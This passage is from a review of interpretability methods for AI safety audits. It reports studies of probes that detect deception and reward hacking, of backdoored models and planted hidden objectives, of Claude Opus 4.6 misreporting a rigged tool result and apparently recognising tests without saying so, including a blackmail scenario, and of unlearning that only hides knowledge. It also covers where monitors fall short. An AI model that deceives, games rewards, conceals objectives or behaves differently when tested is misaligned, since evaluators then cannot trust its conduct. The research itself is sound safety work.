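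Those criteria were fairly lenient. One allowed a change of up to 0.10 logits, 14 times the original result. The other allowed a change of up to 1% of the full range of effects tested, or about 6.5% of the typical effect in the original runs. The replication also did not establish whether the change was larger than for heads with no known role in IOI, because most of the control measurements were too close to numerical rounding error. The experimenters therefore treat the whole result as exploratory.

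The test also leaves out the most important interaction between these heads, because the experimenters fixed the Name Mover's output, which blocked any effect of the S-Inhibition Head on its attention. The two heads are then mainly adding vectors to the same residual stream, so it isn't very surprising that their effects nearly add up. The effects are far from additive when other heads can change their output in response. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the main Name Movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

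*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from causal mediation analysis. An ordinary patch score combines a component's own effect with interactions that depend on the state of other components. In the IOI circuit, these interactions hide some components and exaggerate the effects of others. They argue that changing the estimator or the unit of analysis doesn't reliably remove the interactions, because each remedy fails in predictable ways. Measuring an interaction with a joint patch is more informative than trying to eliminate it, though researchers can test only some of the many possible combinations.

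### Many circuits for one behaviour

Patching may also give different circuits when repeated. In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition, and ran each extraction three times with new words each time.

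Circuits differed within bands as well as between them. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all the connections in either) averaged 0.39 within a band and 0.37 between bands. The differences had little effect on performance. A circuit extracted from one sample worked about equally well on another sample from the same band. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC was choosing among interchangeable routes, and call the apparent differences "phantom specialization".

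Each band's own connections still had a small advantage, which the paper attributes to the replacement values. The advantage was statistically significant when those values came from other prompts, but not when they were averages or zeros. This part of the argument is weaker because zeros reduced the three largest models to near chance, leaving little room for an advantage to appear. With averages, the estimated advantage in those models was larger than with values from other prompts, although not significant.

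A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on the level of detail at which it was tested. A strict test keeps only the connections that ACDC selected. A looser test, which is common in published work, keeps every outgoing connection from any selected component. For the connections shared by all five conditions, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Tests that keep whole attention heads, like O'Neill and Bui's, are similarly permissive, so a method can score well by finding the right heads without finding how they connect.

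These results limit what overlap with a patching circuit can show. If two runs of ACDC overlap by only 0.39, there is little reason to demand more overlap from a method that takes less compute. A similar overlap also doesn't mean similar performance. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits of the same size from attribution patching with integrated gradients overlapped ACDC's by 0.28, but their accuracy was only 2%, compared with 88% for ACDC's. A fairer comparison would repeat both methods, keep the connections that recur, and test whether each circuit works on the other's prompts.

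### Which weaknesses reading avoids

Methods that only read an unaltered run don't create unnatural activations and need no replacement value. Self-repair also doesn't mask a component's direct contribution when these methods measure it. In the example with heads A and B, direct logit attribution gives A its full 3, while ablation gives it 0.6. A head that ranks high by direct contribution and low by ablation may therefore be a real cause with a backup, which a researcher can check by removing it together with the likely backups. Self-repair does affect gradient estimates, because they approximate the same patch. Raising A by 1 lowers B by 0.8, for a net change of 0.2, so the gradient estimate for A's full 3 is also 0.6.

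Direct attribution misses B, as does ablating B alone, because B adds nothing in the intact run. OR gates are also a problem for reading methods, including the patch-free method of He and colleagues. Methods that freeze attention weights miss the effect of S-Inhibition Heads on Name Movers, as the four-measurement test did. Direct attribution also requires researchers to choose an output measure, and O'Neill and Bui's method depends on its negative prompts. These methods also lose the advantage of avoiding unnatural activations if researchers run the network on a dictionary's reconstructions, which Grant and colleagues found to differ from natural activations.

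Reading methods can produce a similar illusion in the pronoun example. A probe would find that the first coordinate predicts the pronoun perfectly, although later layers don't use it. Patching the diagonal misleads by activating a pathway that the network never uses. Patching the whole activation once would correct both mistakes, because the answer would not change.

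## Use in checking models for hidden or harmful behaviour

A safety evaluator may only need to know whether a model is deceiving a user, not which component produces the deception. Even the probe in the pronoun example would be adequate for that.

### When a detector is enough

Suppose a probe flags 99% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million answers, it flags 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. Evaluators must decide whether catching 99 deceptive answers is worth checking about 10,000 false alarms. Learning whether the model uses the probe's direction would not change either number.

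*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes detect an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. This association is enough for monitoring, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that models know when they are cheating.

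Causal questions matter when evaluators want to explain a behaviour, predict it under new conditions or fix it. An explanation implies that the model would have behaved differently without the cause it names. Prediction less clearly requires causal evidence, but evidence that a signal helps to produce the behaviour is a good reason to expect the signal to keep accompanying it on new prompts. Knowing whether the signal helps to produce the behaviour is especially important if developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects the signal, because training might then remove a by-product and leave the behaviour.

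A detector may not show how to fix the behaviour it detects. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Backdoors are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They steered the models along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

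### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

SAE features looked promising as detectors because each one is supposed to represent a single concept. A linear probe can use every entry of an activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features has fewer opportunities to do so, and so might work better on unfamiliar data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, trained probes to recognise harmful intent in user prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes on about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research.

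*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests SAE probes in four difficult settings: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed good at finding spurious correlations and low-quality datasets, but simple baselines achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline.

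Similarly, Marks and colleagues corrected the profession classifier by ablating gender-related features, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on that task.

SAEs may have disappointed partly because they miss most of the features they are meant to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a synthetic test where the true features were known. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations.

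The two probing studies compared ways of reading activations, and neither relied on an intervention to reach its conclusion. The linear probe performed best, and it needs no intervention either. The results are therefore evidence against using dictionaries where labelled examples exist, but not against detecting harmful behaviour from activations. They are weaker evidence against using dictionaries to find problems that nobody has anticipated, because a linear probe needs examples of what it should detect.

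By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved its wider research strategy away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards solving specific safety problems, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. By this standard, patching is worth using only if it helps with the task.

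*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability work will survive by beating methods that never look inside the model, rather than by producing understanding. But those methods may become easier to beat. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar turn towards practical safety work at Anthropic, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the simplest methods that don't look inside it, and it fails when the relevant reasoning isn't written down.

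### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in ordinary sentences, without labelled examples of the property an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA works like an SAE whose list of feature strengths has been replaced by a short text. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The "verbalizer" (AV) turns an activation **h** into a text z, and the "reconstructor" (AR) turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

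$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{AV}(\mathbf{h})}\left[\|\mathbf{h}-\text{AR}(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

Each training step works as follows:

1. The model under study processes some text, and the researchers record its residual stream at one layer, often about two thirds of the way through.
2. They insert the activation into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in place of one token's vector, and the verbalizer writes an explanation.
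3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and predicts the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that led to small errors.

The second step resembles a Patchscope, but the verbalizer is a separate model trained to take activations as input. The NLA reads activations from the model under study without altering its forward pass.

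The objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. When the verbalizer and reconstructor both started as plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. An NLA's explanations may partly reflect how Opus 4.5 imagines a language model, although later training rewards only what helps the reconstructor.

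Reconstruction is measured by the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. NLAs typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The explanations also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation on average harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These tests all covered claims about the input text. Claims about what the model is computing are harder to check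 because there is no text to compare them with.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone used 16 GPUs for a day and a half. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. A linear probe does one multiplication per activation entry, which makes it far more practical for continuous monitoring.

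### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The first two cases below come from that audit, and the other two are separate experiments on the same model.

| Behaviour | What the explanations suggested | Further evidence | Intervention on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering English prompts in another language | The model represented the user as a native speaker of that language | Faulty training data | No |
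| Reporting 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | The model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on it | Attribution graph | No |
| Rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit" | The model had planned "rabbit" by the end of the first line | Steering towards "mouse" | Yes |
| Giving an even number when asked for an odd one | The model represented even numbers as rewarded | Steering from "reward" towards "penalty" | Yes |

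In the first case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In five transcripts, one for each language, the explanations mentioned the language of the answer well before the answer began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in the training data into English but not the answers. They later found data that matched this description.

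The training data support the researchers' account of where the habit came from, but they don't show that the early "Russian" representation caused the Russian answer. Showing that would require ablating the representation. The model still answered in Russian after "champagne" replaced "vodka" in one prompt, so the word "vodka" was not necessary. However, this test changed the input rather than an activation.

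In the tool case, the attribution graph showed a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". This evidence is independent of the NLA, but it is a gradient-based estimate, not a direct test. The NLA explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Their conclusion depends on when the explanations mention deception, and the graph does not test it.

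In the steering experiments, researchers edited an explanation, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. In Opus, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related changes such as "carrots" to "cheese", altered the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, which is closer to patching, did not change the rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning. The Opus result therefore shows that the added difference can influence the rhyme, but not that the explanation captured the whole plan.

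Steering towards "mouse" might also simply make the word "mouse" more likely. The number experiment avoids this problem because the edit replaced only "reward" with "penalty". The model still gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, which is better evidence that the representation affected the choice. However, the original behaviour varied with the size of the promised reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface.

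### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better on it than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators usually notice this only when the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

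To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. A language-model grader checked the explanations for references to a test or benchmark, and one such explanation was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

The NLA method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts for awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model's text never mentioned being tested. The text mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation. The NLA method flagged fewer transcripts there than reading the text did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.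 Even the NLA explanations at tokens right next to a written mention of the test did not refer to it. Failing to find awareness of being tested with an NLA is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it.

The percentages also depend on the rule for combining explanations. If one flagged explanation is enough to flag a transcript, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of explanations independently, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 explanations each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Comparisons between evaluations are more informative than any single figure. Some flagged explanations mention only a format, such as a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark), and a model can recognise the style of a question without suspecting a test.

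Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers instead changed the conditions to make that belief more or less likely, then checked whether the NLA measure changed too:

- They compared evaluations with real use, where the measure was generally lower. This comparison relied on reading alone.
- They rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. This changed the input but not the activations directly.
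- They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched control prompt. In six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away from it lowered it. This was the only intervention on activations.

The steering test is less independent than it seems because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. If the verbalizer received the steered activations, it may have just described what the researchers had added. The rewritten prompts avoid that problem, but rewriting also removes the benchmark format that some explanations mention.

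The evidence suggests that NLAs detect something that varies with how much a prompt resembles a test, even when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention one. It doesn't show whether this representation makes the model behave better. To find out, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether harmful behaviour becomes more common.

### Finding a planted objective

Auditing methods are easier to evaluate when researchers have planted the hidden behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Its training documents described 52 invented biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and further training taught it to act on 47 of them. Three of four human auditing teams found this hidden objective. Their methods included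 SAE features, analysis of the training data and conversations with the model. An ordinary search for related text in the training data also did well, which weakened the case that SAEs were necessary.

A second 2025 study, led by Trenton Bricken, gave the task to an AI agent. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the altered model's own data, but failed with one trained on data that lacked the documents about the invented biases. The successful SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agent find incriminating documents.

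Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, and trained an NLA and an SAE on general data only. With the NLA, the auditor could discover the objective without seeing the model's training data. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations at points along the response, and found references to known biases in reward models. The SAE did not reliably help. It revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

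This result is promising for a method that reads activations, but it has limits. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented research. An auditor with access to a model's weights could also start from a copy, but the verbalizer might then add knowledge that wasn't in the activation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a similar concern, that a verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor and that nobody can trace an explanation to a particular part of the activation.

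NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it found the invented research almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found.

The successful runs relied on reading and conversation, and the researchers could confirm the answer because they already knew the planted objective. In an audit of a naturally trained model, the same explanations would only be leads, and the auditor would need to confirm them by finding matching training data, testing predictions about the model's behaviour or intervening.

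### Neurons as detectors

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026) tested detectors that need no dictionary, verbalizer or labelled examples. The detectors used a model's own MLP neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found these neurons easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

For each concept, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and readouts of the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. The choice therefore depends on both what activates a neuron and how it affects the output, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommended for feature descriptions.

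The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This part of the study required no intervention. As with SAEs, a trained classifier is usually the better choice when labels are available. Neurons are more useful when the kind of harm is new and nobody has collected examples of it.

Shone and Dunlap also steered models by adding the neurons' output vectors, which worked about as well as trained steering methods. Unlike the detection results, this result required an intervention.

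One method for auditing finetuned models compares each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. It helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with backdoors, models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training ("emergent misalignment"), and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data ("subliminal learning"). Finetuning was also found to reuse functions that neurons acquired during pretraining, which may explain why neurons remain useful for interpreting the finetuned model. The method requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

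*Watch the Weights* (2025) had already used the difference between two versions of a model for auditing. The method finds the main directions in which finetuning changed the weights, then monitors how closely activations align with them. In public versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, it revealed subjects that finetuning had emphasised, including marketing strategies and prompt writing for the image generator Midjourney.

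Both studies also examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The method in *Watch the Weights* detected, with up to 95.42% accuracy, when a model was processing a supposedly forgotten topic. Steering the model with a single added direction then recovered some of the information. This is much stronger evidence that the knowledge remained than detection is, because a model could recognise a topic after losing the facts about it, but a single direction is unlikely to contain those facts.
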